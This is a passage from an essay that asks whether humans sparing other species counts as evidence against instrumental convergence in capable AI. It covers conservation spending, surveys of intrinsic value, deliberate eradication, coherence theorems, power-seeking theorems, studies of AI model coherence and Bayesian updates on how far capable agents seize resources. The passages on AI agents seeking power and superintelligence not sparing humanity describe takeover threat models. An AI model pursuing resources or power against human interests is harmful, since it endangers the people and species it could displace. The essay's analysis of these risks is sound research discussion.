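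But usefulness explains the large share of spending that goes to salmon and steelhead. Chinook salmon accounted for 18 percent of all the spending that Moore and colleagues recorded, and steelhead for 14 percent. With coho, sockeye and chum salmon, the total comes to roughly two-fifths. These fish support commercial and sport fishing. They also have spiritual and cultural importance for the indigenous peoples of the Pacific Northwest, so not all of this money is spent to provide fish to catch and eat.

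Agencies also spent about 30 percent more on species whose protection conflicted with economic development than on otherwise similar species without such a conflict. Officials are supposed to use conflict only to break ties between species of equal priority, but in Borck's data a bottom-priority species in conflict with development received more than a top-priority species that was not. A species in the path of a dam may simply need more lawyers, surveys and land purchases, so the extra spending does not prove that people love it more. The effect of conflict also became too uncertain to rely on when Moore and colleagues followed the same species over time. The spending does show that much of the effort goes to places where somebody wants the land for something else, and the plankton explanation cannot account for those cases.

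People also spare other species partly to avoid costly conflict, but the costs come from other people. The US Endangered Species Act forbids harming a listed species, which can include destroying its habitat. A landowner who leaves a woodpecker's trees standing may fear the penalty and care nothing for the woodpecker. The penalty fully explains that landowner's restraint, but it was imposed by voters and legislators, not by the woodpecker, and they must have had some reason. Vucetich (2025) found in *Support for the US Endangered Species Act Is High and Steady* that public support for the act has remained at about 84 percent and opposition at about 12 percent. Rural and urban people support it equally, and support among conservatives has grown. One person's apparent fear of punishment can therefore depend on what many other people value.

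### What people say they value

Conservationists disagree about why people should protect wildlife. When the biologist Michael Soulé set out the principles of conservation biology in 1985, he included the claim that the diversity of life has intrinsic value, whether or not it is useful. Others think the strongest reason to protect nature is that it benefits people. Still others consider the dispute pointless because both views lead to the same policies.

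Vucetich, Bruskotter and Nelson, in *Evaluating whether nature's intrinsic value is an axiom*, argue that valuing species for their own sake leads to different policies than valuing them only for their usefulness. Most rare species do little for people because they are rare. The American chestnut was once valuable, but too few of the trees remain for it to contribute much. A rare species might turn out to be useful, but Vucetich and colleagues think this slim chance would almost always be worth less than the profit from exploiting its habitat. If they are right, people who cared only about usefulness would let most rare species go. They would save some, though perhaps only for a while, so that they could learn more before making an irreversible decision.

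Surveys about intrinsic value measure people's moral opinions, which may not match what they want. For example, someone can agree that toads matter in their own right but feel nothing for them.

With that warning, the belief that wildlife has intrinsic value is very common. The same three researchers reported in The Conversation's *Does nature have value beyond what it provides humans?* that more than 82 percent of people in an Ohio survey and 81 percent of adults in a national one agreed with it. Hunters agreed about as readily as people who do not hunt.

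Many older surveys are less reliable because of their wording. Vucetich and colleagues examined 42 statements that researchers had used to separate people who think only humans have intrinsic value from those who think other parts of nature do too. Most of the statements could put people in the wrong group. For example, someone who thinks forests exist purely for human enjoyment could agree that "Forests give us a sense of peace and well-being", but researchers had treated agreement as a sign of valuing forests for their own sake. A better statement is that wildlife is valuable *only* if people get to use it, because anyone who sees further value in wildlife should disagree.

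Even well-worded answers predict little about how people act. In the Ohio survey, researchers asked whether it would be acceptable to kill or otherwise interfere with a bear that had come near homes where children and pets were playing, one that had raided a garbage can, and one that had broken into houses. People who believed in the intrinsic value of wildlife answered only slightly differently from people who did not, and there was no clear difference in the case of the break-in. Vucetich and colleagues do not find this surprising. They explain that someone who believes a bear has intrinsic value needs a good reason to kill it, and some people may think a break-in is a good reason.

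*A Flexible Inventory of Survey Items for Environmental Concepts* (2024) reports a study in which 449 Americans responded to 85 new statements about 13 environmental beliefs. A shortened set of these statements accounted for 23 percent of the variation in how environmentally people behaved. Belief that nature is sacred predicted behaviour, but belief that nature has value beyond its use to humans predicted almost none of it. The study measured environmental behaviour in general, not the sparing of species, so it bears on the question only indirectly. Still, treating something as sacred seems closer to valuing it terminally than agreeing with a statement about its moral status does.

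A 2018 survey of nearly 45,000 people across all 50 US states asked about attitudes to animals more broadly, extending earlier work by Teel, Manfredo and colleagues in the West (Ohio State University). The two largest groups were "mutualists", 35 percent of the public, who see animals as companions that deserve care and perhaps rights, and "traditionalists", 28 percent, who see wildlife as a resource to manage for people's benefit (Ozbenian and Pfaffko, 2019). Between 2004 and 2018, the traditionalist share fell from 28 to 18 percent in California but did not change in North Dakota.

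Only 12 percent of Americans oppose the Endangered Species Act. If the two surveys describe the same public, more than half of the traditionalists must support the Act or have no view on it. Some people who regard animals as resources may want to conserve them for later use. Others may have mixed feelings that a single label doesn't capture.

People who have to live with wild animals may also be less willing to put the animals' interests first. *International disparities in conservation priorities* compares ten groups of people in Britain, the United States and sub-Saharan Africa. Respondents in rural Britain were the most inclined to put the interests of wild animals before those of people, and respondents in Tanzania were the least. Tanzanians may value wildlife just as much as rural Britons do but have more to lose, since rural Britain has no lions or elephants. The pattern doesn't simply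 divide rich countries from poor ones, since people in Mau, in Kenya, put animals first more often than rural Americans did.

The last-human thought experiment asks whether destroying other species is wrong even when no human would be left to benefit from them. Lan, Sinhababu and Carrasco (2022), in *Recognition of intrinsic values of sentient beings*, put a version of it to 1,508 people in Singapore. A war has killed everyone except one person, who is about to die and sets a device to destroy all other life on Earth 1,000 months later. Participants rated how wrong the act was. Agreement that sentient beings (those that can feel) have intrinsic value predicted these ratings better than agreement that ecosystems or organisms without feelings have it. This fits the preference for vertebrates in the spending data, though participants didn't have to give anything up to condemn an imaginary person.

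Lan and colleagues were testing *relational value*, which some conservationists propose as a way out of the dispute between intrinsic and instrumental value. Nature can matter to people, on this view, because of a relationship with it that is more than use. For example, a river may be part of a fishing community's identity, so that another river with just as many fish would not replace it. The river's value is then not simply instrumental. It is not intrinsic either, because it depends on the community's tie to the river, and Lan and colleagues call a thing's value intrinsic only if the thing is valuable whatever its relations to others.

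Most relational value can be grouped with terminal value when explaining why people spare things. A community that values its river in this way wants that particular river to survive and would not accept a substitute. But people protect things for this reason only if they have a relationship with them, and they seldom have one with an unnamed beetle. Relational value also partly overlaps with usefulness. Its defenders count humanity's dependence on nature for air, food and the basic conditions of life as relational, but people would have a reason to preserve those however they felt about nature.

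When people describe their own reasons, they often give intrinsic rather than relational ones. In *Balancing landscape values and tourism choices*, researchers asked 572 locals, tourists and other visitors to mark places they valued on a map. They classed the value as intrinsic for 53 percent of the marks, relational for 23 percent, and a mixture of relational and instrumental for the rest. When people used their own words, the intrinsic share rose to 77 percent. People may find it natural to say that a place is valuable in itself even when they value it because they remember going there as a child.

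### Species that people would be glad to lose

A person might protect an eagle for many reasons. Motives are easier to separate when a species is harmful and people have the means to remove it. People who value species in general for their own sake would be at least somewhat reluctant to remove it, while people who had held back only because conflict was too difficult or dangerous would attack as soon as it became easy and safe enough.

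The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae burrow into the flesh of living warm-blooded animals. It kills livestock and occasionally people. People usually eradicate it by breeding enormous numbers of the flies, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them from planes. Wild females that mate with sterile males produce no offspring, so the population collapses. People used this technique to remove the screwworm from North America, some Caribbean islands and, until a recent resurgence, Central America, with little or no public resistance.

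The fly survives across most of South America, probably because eradicating it there would cost too much. This is a pure case of the jellyfish explanation. Cheaper methods are now arriving, including an engineered strain in which the females die unless they receive an antibiotic. This lets breeders release only males, which need less radiation to sterilize them and compete better for mates. A gene drive, which passes a chosen trait to nearly all offspring, might reduce the cost further if scientists can develop one.

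*Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Science*) considers whether people should eradicate the screwworm completely. The nineteen authors include ethicists, conservation biologists and social scientists, whom one would expect to be unusually attached to species. Most of them find the case for eradication compelling. They give weight to the suffering the screwworm causes, and the evidence so far suggests that ecosystems do not depend on it. The group concludes that the value of a species is high but "not absolute and overriding", and that deliberate extinction could be acceptable, but only extremely rarely.

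Kaebnick and colleagues are more hesitant about eradicating *Anopheles gambiae*, the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Malaria kills more than half a million people a year, and they think the case for eradicating these mosquitoes is arguably even stronger than the case for eradicating the screwworm. But they think it would be enough to eliminate the parasite that causes malaria, using bed nets, vaccines, better health care and perhaps mosquitoes altered so that they can't carry it. They would accept local and temporary suppression of the mosquitoes if necessary. Eliminating the parasite would also be a deliberate extinction, but they find it easier to justify.

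Rats and mice threaten rare birds on many islands, and conservationists are willing to eradicate them there. Yet Kaebnick and colleagues know of nobody who would accept more than a negligible risk that a gene drive might escape and destroy one of these species worldwide. Scientists are therefore trying to design drives that fade out or affect only particular populations. People have a practical reason to kill these animals wherever they are pests, but they are accepting extra cost and delay to make sure that the species survive elsewhere.

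Caution could explain some of this reluctance, since nobody knows exactly what would happen if all house mice disappeared, and laboratories use many mice. It explains less of the hesitation over insects. Scientists could keep a colony of screwworms for future study after the wild ones were gone, and Kaebnick and colleagues would still count the species as fully extinct. If people were reluctant even then, their reluctance would look more like terminal value.

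That value is greater for some species than for others. Conservation biologists have exterminated parasites, including the condor louse, while trying to save their endangered hosts. Kaebnick and colleagues suspect that a dislike of parasites, or a feeling that some creatures rank lower than others, may influence such decisions. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, similarly observes that people rush to protect the panda but not the giant earwig.

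People who think directly about extinction still don't treat it casually. The Hastings Center's *The existential possibilities for genome modification of species* warns that the case for eradicating the screwworm does little to justify an aggressive "God Squad", the nickname of a US government committee that can exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act. The screwworm tortures its hosts, but a fish in the way of a dam doesn't, so anyone who wanted to let the fish die out would need a different argument.

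### What is left for terminal value

How much each explanation covers depends on whether we count species or effort. If we count species, most must be spared because their interests don't clash with ours. Moore and colleagues used a database of about 64,600 North American species and subspecies, and around 60 percent had no known conservation status. Only about 2.5 percent of those in their analysis were on the endangered species list. People have never considered whether to spare most of the others, and many of these species would be at risk if someone found a use for their habitat.

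Humans spare far fewer species because they are easier to avoid than to destroy. These are mainly pests, parasites and dangerous animals. This group will probably shrink as tools such as gene drives improve, unless people decide to hold back for other reasons. Humans also spare species that are useful to them, including pollinators, fish stocks and the forests that protect a city's water. These are a small fraction of all species, but people put a great deal of effort into protecting them.

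Terminal value matters most where people deliberately spend money to conserve a species. Roughly three-fifths of the American spending went to species other than salmon and steelhead. These include the red-cockaded woodpecker ($583 million over 24 years), the desert tortoise ($482 million) and the northern spotted owl ($381 million), none of which feeds anyone or protects a crop. Some of this money also paid for things people use, such as healthier rivers and places to watch birds, but some of the salmon money reflected attachment to the fish. If terminal value accounts for about half of the total, which is a guess, the terminal-value reply holds for a large part of conservation but only a tiny part of sparing.

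The amounts also suggest that this value is usually weak. Recorded spending was about $25 billion over those 24 years, or $3 to $4 a year per American. People also accept land-use restrictions that give up some timber and building land to keep an owl or a tortoise in existence, and the cost of these restrictions is unknown and possibly much larger.

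## Whether humans spare species because they are not consistent maximisers

According to the incoherence reply, humans leave land unfarmed and animals unhunted because they are inconsistent, easily satisfied or divided among themselves. This explanation would apply even if nobody wanted the desert tortoise to exist. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about agents that pursue their goals competently, so on this view human behaviour does not test it.

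But inconsistency, contentment and division are different things, and an agent can be contented or have many competing goals while being perfectly coherent.

### Incoherent, divided or easily satisfied

Suppose a land trust prefers a marsh to a meadow, a meadow to a wood, and a wood to a marsh. It owns the wood. A dealer offers it the meadow in exchange for the wood and $1,000, and the trust accepts. It then pays another $1,000 to swap the meadow for the marsh, and a third $1,000 to swap the marsh for the wood. The trust owns the wood again but has $3,000 less, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. No single ranking fits the trust's choices, so the trust is not a coherent agent.

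John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. The agent can rank any two options or call them equally good (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity), which is the condition the land trust breaks. Its preference between two options stays the same when both are mixed with the same chance of a third (independence). No outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it always settles the choice (continuity).

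An agent with many goals can still be a consistent maximiser. For example, a country with 100 hectares might value *x* hectares of farmland at 3√*x* and *y* hectares of forest at √*y*, so that each extra hectare of either kind adds less than the one before. The total value is highest when *x* is nine times *y*, so the country farms 90 hectares and keeps 10 as forest. If it acquires another 100 hectares, it farms 180 and keeps 20 as forest. The country always wants more land but never clears all of its forest, and its choices are coherent because they always maximise the same measure of value.

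An agent whose goals can be satisfied may also be coherent. If a farmer wants to plough 60 of 100 hectares and has no use for more, he leaves the other 40 unploughed. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, says that maximising utility leads to an interest in controlling everything, but she allows for exceptions, such as an agent that has an easily satisfied utility function or cares only about the near future. The farmer is a poor model of conservation, though, because he has no reason to stop a neighbour from ploughing the 40 hectares. He might even plough a few of them himself, in case of a bad harvest.

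Division is harder to classify because coherent people can form an incoherent group. Suppose the land trust has three members. The first ranks marsh above meadow above wood, the second meadow above wood above marsh, and the third wood above marsh above meadow. Each member is consistent, but if they vote on two habitats at a time, the majority prefers marsh to meadow, meadow to wood, and wood to marsh, which is the same cycle that the dealer exploited.

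"Humans are not maximisers" can mean that humans do not maximise resources or that their preferences are incoherent. The first claim is true but irrelevant, since instrumental convergence does not require them to maximise resources. Only the second would put human behaviour outside the scope of the thesis.

### The price of 2,000 birds

People do seem to be inconsistent about nature. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues told shoppers at two American malls that birds were dying in open ponds of waste oil. They asked how much each household would pay for nets to cover the ponds. Some shoppers read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. (Retellings often make the birds seabirds, but they were migratory waterfowl.)

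Households were willing to pay only a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds. The first 2,000 birds were worth 4 cents each to a household, and the next 198,000 were worth about a thousandth of that each. But each person saw only one number, so no one gave inconsistent answers. Someone who just wanted the ponds covered might have given the same answer to all three versions. The questionnaires also described the largest number as only about 2 percent of the bird population, which may have made all three losses sound small.

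Economists have argued about such results ever since, partly because courts can use these surveys to set damages. Exxon, which faced claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, paid for some of the research. Critics of the surveys claimed that hardly anyone except Exxon and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had tested whether separate groups would pay more for more nature. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* counters that there are over 30 such tests. In *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999), separate groups offered significantly more for a larger set of endangered species than for part of it. But when the same people valued both the part and the whole, they did not offer significantly more for the whole, even though they could see both questions and could have made their answers consistent.

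The dispute continues. Whitehead (2024) concedes that Desvousges and two co-authors found a mistake in his criticism of one of their later studies, but says that correcting it does not change his conclusions. He argues that most of the other 11 mistakes they allege are standard practice.

Even if the original result is sound, it shows only that people are inconsistent about *how much* to pay for wildlife, not that they pay because they are inconsistent. More consistent people could spend far more on conservation or almost nothing, depending on which of their answers they kept. If every bird counts equally, keeping the answer of $80 for 2,000 birds would make 200,000 birds worth $8,000, while keeping the answer of $88 for 200,000 birds would make 2,000 worth 88 cents.

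### Would inconsistent people protect the same owl for decades?

A coherent agent can value nature, so conservation does not prove that humans are incoherent. Incoherence could still be why humans spare other species if it explained the pattern of what they protect, but on its own it predicts the wrong pattern.

With circular preferences, the land trust's holdings depend on how recently the dealer offered it a trade. If people conserved species only because their preferences were circular, we would expect them to protect a forest one year and sell it the next, even though neither the forest nor the timber had changed in value. We would also expect people to pay to destroy habitats they had no use for. Some of this happens, but public support for the US Endangered Species Act has held steady, and American agencies have paid to protect the northern spotted owl for more than two decades.

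Conservation spending also consistently favours birds over beetles, a pattern that random error would not produce. Perhaps this preference is a bias that people would disown if they thought about it more, but a bias that stays the same for decades affects birds in the same way as a goal does. Anyone trying to predict what people will do next should therefore treat the bias as a goal.

One kind of incoherence could produce steady behaviour. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, describes someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make the person prefer it, as it would if they were indifferent. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. It violates the completeness condition because the person neither prefers one option nor ranks the two as equal.

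Many people may have a preferential gap between a forest and a mine, meaning that they prefer neither and that a slightly richer seam of ore wouldn't change this. If they stick with whatever is already there when they have no preference, the forest may stand for a century without anyone ever having preferred it. This may well explain some sparing, such as why governments rarely sell old national parks. It doesn't explain as well why anyone sets up a new park. The neighbours who bought the forest in the Mianus River Gorge, for example, could compare their options and preferred to keep the forest.

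Incoherence probably explains some of the waste, such as the extra money spent on low-priority species that are in the way of development. An agent that wanted as many species as possible to survive would have spent that money elsewhere. This inefficiency is compatible with humans sincerely wanting to conserve other species.

### If humans are not maximisers, why would machines be?

The incoherence reply also excludes evidence that would support instrumental convergence. If human conduct is no guide to what capable agents do, then defenders of instrumental convergence must disregard cleared forests and emptied fisheries as well as nature reserves, since the same people were responsible for all of them.

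Humans came to dominate every other species without being coherent, so capability evidently does not require coherence, and capable machines may not be coherent either. Thorstad points out that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit assume that artificial agents will act roughly like maximisers of expected utility, an assumption that may not be obvious.

The traditional answer is that incoherent agents lose things they value, as the land trust did, and that sufficiently advanced agents will not accept such losses. Writers on AI safety often add that "coherence theorems" prove the first part, that an agent is liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards unless it acts as though it maximises expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses or exploitation.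 Dutch book arguments do, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which concerns how to act on observations, assumes complete and transitive preferences.

The remaining arguments are money pumps, which need assumptions of their own. Suppose an agent has A, prefers A to a slightly worse version A−, and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with something worse than it had. But its preferences don't require it to make the second swap. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can see which trades are coming, this policy protects it from every money pump of this kind and never makes it act against its preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has constructed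 money pumps against violations of the other three conditions too, but those assume complete preferences.

Thornley's argument is good against the claim that advanced agents *must* become coherent, but it doesn't show that they won't. Incomplete preferences also wouldn't make an agent uninterested in resources, since a person who cannot choose between the egg and the album would still be glad to have enough money for both.

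Grace argues that perfect utility maximisation takes more computation than any physical system could carry out, so everything that pursues goals is at best what she calls a *pseudo-agent*. She imagines a range from a thermostat to a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. A useful AI might fall well short of the far end of that range. It could plan and forecast as a person trying to make Walmart profitable would, without ever considering whether to manipulate everybody's brains to that end. Buyers might prefer such an AI, just as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

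Grace accepts that coherence arguments describe some pressure on a system to change itself, but she doubts that this pressure always makes the system more consistent. Her example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If the agent notices a problem with the oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, its preferences are still circular.

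Her doubts give limited comfort, because she also thinks that humans are already enough like utility maximisers to be alarming, even though they may not be far along the range. Humans have greatly harmed other species despite being incoherent, which weakens the case for treating human incoherence as a reason for calm about AI.

### Easygoing people and a species that is not

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the behaviour of humanity as a whole matters here, not that of easygoing individuals. Plenty of people lived contentedly in peasant huts without wondering why the stars burned, but over the centuries humanity spread across more land, forged stronger metals and worked out how stars burn. In his phrase, it "collectively went hard". He also warns against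 reading too much into a friend's apparent lack of ambition to rule the universe, since the friend has never been offered the chance.

This seems right about humanity, but it is hard to reconcile with the incoherence reply. If humanity as a whole is determined enough to count as evidence for instrumental convergence, its nature reserves should count as evidence too. That determination also makes reserves more puzzling. A single determined logger or poacher can undo the restraint of a thousand easygoing ones, so a reserve in a valuable place survives only if others work to defend it.

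Yudkowsky's second argument is that AI developers will keep discarding easygoing machines for commercial reasons, whether or not any theorem about coherence holds. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and he argues that training a system to solve harder problems tends to make it more tenacious. Grace's example of the rule-following employee is the natural reply, since buyers can want a system to be tenacious at its task without wanting it to be tenacious in everything. Which of them is right depends on whether training can produce such a system.

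Yudkowsky's third argument is about *satisficers*, agents that settle for any outcome that is good enough. Building a maximiser may itself be good enough, and it may also take the least effort. For example, a town that wants only enough timber for the winter might hire a company and pay it by the tonne, which would give the company no reason to stop once the town had enough. But building a maximiser is only one way to satisfice, and he does not show that a satisficer would usually choose it. Delegation can also favour conservation, since a public with a mild fondness for wildlife can pay people to protect it full time.

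### Seeking power without maximising anything

Turner and colleagues' theorem about keeping options open applied to agents that choose the best plan available. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends it to agents that choose in many other ways. One example is a version of the video game Pac-Man with three outcomes. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can have a cherry or an apple.

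There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. An agent that picks the highest value avoids the ghost in four of them, and so does an agent that picks the lowest. A satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to avoid the ghost in two of the six and has an even chance in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for agents that are only more likely to pick better options, for agents that look at a few random options and take the best, and for *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the top fraction of their options.

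These agents are all *retargetable*, meaning that whenever one set of values leads them to the ghost, shuffling the values can lead them to the fruit. The result does not apply to an agent that always goes left whatever its values, because that agent is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, because a method that can train a system to do many different things can also train it to do things that require power.

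This seriously weakens the idea that only perfect maximisers would seek power. But the result applies widely partly because it shows little about any particular agent. It even covers an agent that picks among the three outcomes by rolling a die, since that agent survives two times in three, though nobody would say it was trying to survive. Most of the decision rules also start from a utility function, so they describe agents that follow a consistent ranking badly and leave out agents like the land trust that have no consistent ranking. Thorstad's objection to counting reshuffled values applies as much here as it did to the original theorem.

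### Do AI models become more coherent as they improve?

The incoherence reply works only if capable machines, unlike humans, pursue goals consistently. Since 2025, researchers have been able to test AI models for this consistency, with mixed results.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They gave models each question at least 30 times and split the errors into *bias*, where a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and *variance*, where its answers scatter. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of total error that comes from variance.

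That share grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, whether they were doing science questions, coding tasks or safety tests. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so question difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. Longer chains of reasoning may simply be able to justify more of the possible answers. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose noisily.

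In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM objects that this is not what people usually mean by incoherence. A model that almost never errs could score as extremely incoherent if its few errors were scattered, yet still be very good at achieving its goals. In reply, the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They stood by the result on task length, but their revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

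*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) then identified a fault in the measure. On multiple-choice questions, the measure is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a weak model answers two questions nine times each. It gives the same wrong answer to the first every time and gets the second right eight times out of nine, so its score is 1/10. A stronger model gets the first question right every time and does equally well on the second. Its score is 1/1, the maximum, although it changes its answers no more often than the weak model does.

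When Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data with four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree, inconsistency fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families they examined. They also asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic 175 clear questions, 20 times each. Most of the questions involved high stakes or plain matters of right and wrong. Every model kept to a single position on at least 71 percent of the questions, and the most consistent model did so on 94 percent. Consistency depended on training as well as ability. GPT-4.1 described itself consistently when asked who it was, but after extra training on insecure code it gave five incompatible identities.

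An agent can give the same answer twice and still have preferences that don't fit one ranking, which is the kind of coherence money pumps test. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that the choices of larger models fit a utility function better. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) disputes this after testing whether 16 models' preferences changed steadily as the options changed by degrees. With reasoning switched off, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed the strictest test 25 percent of the time, the middle version 54 percent and the largest 41 percent. Some much smaller models did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on. If greater capability does not reliably bring this kind of coherence, humans may be more representative of capable agents than the incoherence reply implies.

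## How far the observation should change anyone's mind

If humans are even roughly representative of capable agents, how they treat other species is evidence about such agents. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first, and the ratio of the two likelihoods measures how strongly. For example, someone who wakes up to a wet street might consider three explanations: it rained, a street-cleaning lorry went past, or neither happened. The wet street all but rules out the third, but it doesn't help to choose between the first two because either would have left the street wet.

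### Three hypotheses about capable agents

People who argue about instrumental convergence may have any of these in mind:

- *S*: capable agents take whatever they can use, even at the expense of other things they value.
- *W*: resources help with most goals, so capable agents tend to seek them, but they spare what they value enough.
- *N*: capable agents have no general tendency to seek resources.

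If S is true, capable agents maximise resources. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank fits W but not S, because he values other things more than the money. Someone who believes N can accept that resources would help with many goals but thinks agents mostly don't try to get them.

Humans also spend resources to keep species that give them little in return, such as the red-cockaded woodpecker. These cases are the ones that matter here, because even a resource maximiser would protect a species that returned at least as much as its protection used.

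Suppose, purely for illustration, that before looking at humans someone gives S a probability of 0.3, W 0.5 and N 0.2. This person thinks the chance of seeing such conservation is 0.05 if S is true and 0.6 if W or N is true. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.015, 0.30 and 0.12, which add to 0.435. Dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities, about 0.03 for S, 0.69 for W and 0.28 for N.

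S is now much less probable. W is still 2.5 times as probable as N, because conservation was equally likely under both. N rose from 0.20 to 0.28 only because S fell, and W rose in the same proportion, so N's rise is not evidence against instrumental convergence in general.

One can dispute the equal likelihoods. If capable agents had no general tendency to seek resources, they would leave a great deal alone, so *sparing* may be more likely under N. But *conservation* may be less likely under N, because a forest needs guards only if somebody wants to cut it down, and The Nature Conservancy gathers resources on a large scale to protect habitats. If we lower the likelihood of *conservation* under N to 0.3, W becomes five times as probable as N.

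### Adding the cleared land

Humans have also taken a great deal from other species. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Nature Asia's *Human movement surpasses that of all land animals* (2025) reports that the total biomass of wild mammals has more than halved, and that of marine mammals has fallen by around 70 percent.

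People are both clearing and protecting forests. They have cleared about 489 million hectares since 1990, 88 percent of it in the tropics, according to Carbon Brief's *Five charts showing how global deforestation is declining*. The UN food agency FAO (2025) found that legally protected areas gained 251 million hectares of forest over the same period and now contain about a fifth of the world's total. Deforestation has slowed from 17.6 million hectares a year in the 1990s to 10.9 million in the past decade.

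Suppose a species that conserves has a 0.95 chance of also doing this much clearing under S, 0.8 under W and 0.2 under N. Updating again gives probabilities of about 0.05 for S, 0.86 for W and 0.09 for N. The clearing has raised W to about ten times the probability of N.

Other inputs give different results:

| Change to the example | S | W | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Conservation has a likelihood of 0.3 under S | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
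| Clearing has a likelihood of 0.6 under N | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| The priors are 0.9 for S, 0.08 for W and 0.02 for N | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.03 |

Someone might choose the second row if they think protecting woodpeckers benefits people in some hidden way, perhaps through tourism or a good reputation. The third row suits someone who thinks humans are unusually acquisitive because natural selection favoured ancestors who gathered food and held territory. Human greed would then be poor evidence about capable agents in general, and W's lead over N would grow only a little. In the last row, someone who was 90 percent sure of S still changes their mind a lot, ending at about even odds.

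N doesn't become more probable relative to W in any row. That would happen only if agents with no general tendency to seek resources were more likely than the agents W describes to produce the whole record, including both farms and reserves.

Human conservation should therefore mainly change the minds of people who believed S, and hardly affect those who already believed W. Rejecting S also offers limited comfort, because under W an agent spares what it values enough, but it may not value us and can still do terrible harm.

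### Could anything count against W?

A sceptic may suspect that W does well only because its defenders can explain any outcome. They can say that people who clear a forest were seeking resources and that people who protect one must have valued it.

Yudkowsky criticises this way of reasoning in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He describes Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 wrote about how courts convicted them. If the accused had led a wicked life, that proved her guilt. If she had led a good life, that proved it too, because witches try to appear virtuous. Yudkowsky's objection is that an outcome and its opposite cannot both support the same hypothesis. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E, probability theory requires that

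P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Here P(H | E) means the probability of H after we see E. By the equation, our current probability of H is the average of the probabilities we might end up with, weighted by how likely we are to end up with each. So if seeing E would raise our confidence in H, the absence of E must lower that confidence.

In the first update, conservation had a probability of 0.435, and observing it lowered the probability of S from 0.30 to 0.03. If humans had conserved nothing, the probability of S would have risen to 0.50. The average of 0.03 and 0.50, weighted by the probability of each observation, is 0.30, which has to match the starting probability. So anyone who would have treated a world without nature reserves as evidence for S has to treat the existence of reserves as evidence against it.

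W passes the same test. The clearing can support W only because its absence would have counted against W. If humans had conserved some species and cleared very little land, the second update would have lowered the probability of W from 0.69 to 0.38 and raised that of N to 0.61.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a more recent version of the charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They accuse Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares of holding a theory of AI motives that explains data only after the fact and never makes clear predictions. They don't ask for evidence from an actual superintelligence, but they do want the theory to make testable predictions about earlier systems. They compare Yudkowsky and Soares to someone who sees a colleague bring homemade cookies to the office and reasons that many goals could lead a person to share cookies, including a plan to poison everyone.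 This reasoning is correct, but it doesn't justify suspecting the colleague without specific evidence.

Barnett and colleagues are writing about AI, but a defender of W can make a similar mistake about wildlife. If our only evidence that people value a forest is that they left it standing, then "agents spare what they value enough" is true by definition and predicts nothing. To test W, we need some other way to find out what agents value. For humans, we can do this at least roughly by asking which species they want to save. American spending on species tends to follow the answers. It might not have, so this is modest support for W.

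Even then, no single farm or reserve could refute a claim about what agents *tend* to do. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* objects that whenever someone closes off one route to extinction, believers find another. One reply is that enough evidence could in principle change minds even if the belief were unfalsifiable. This seems right for W too. It could become very improbable without anyone disproving it.

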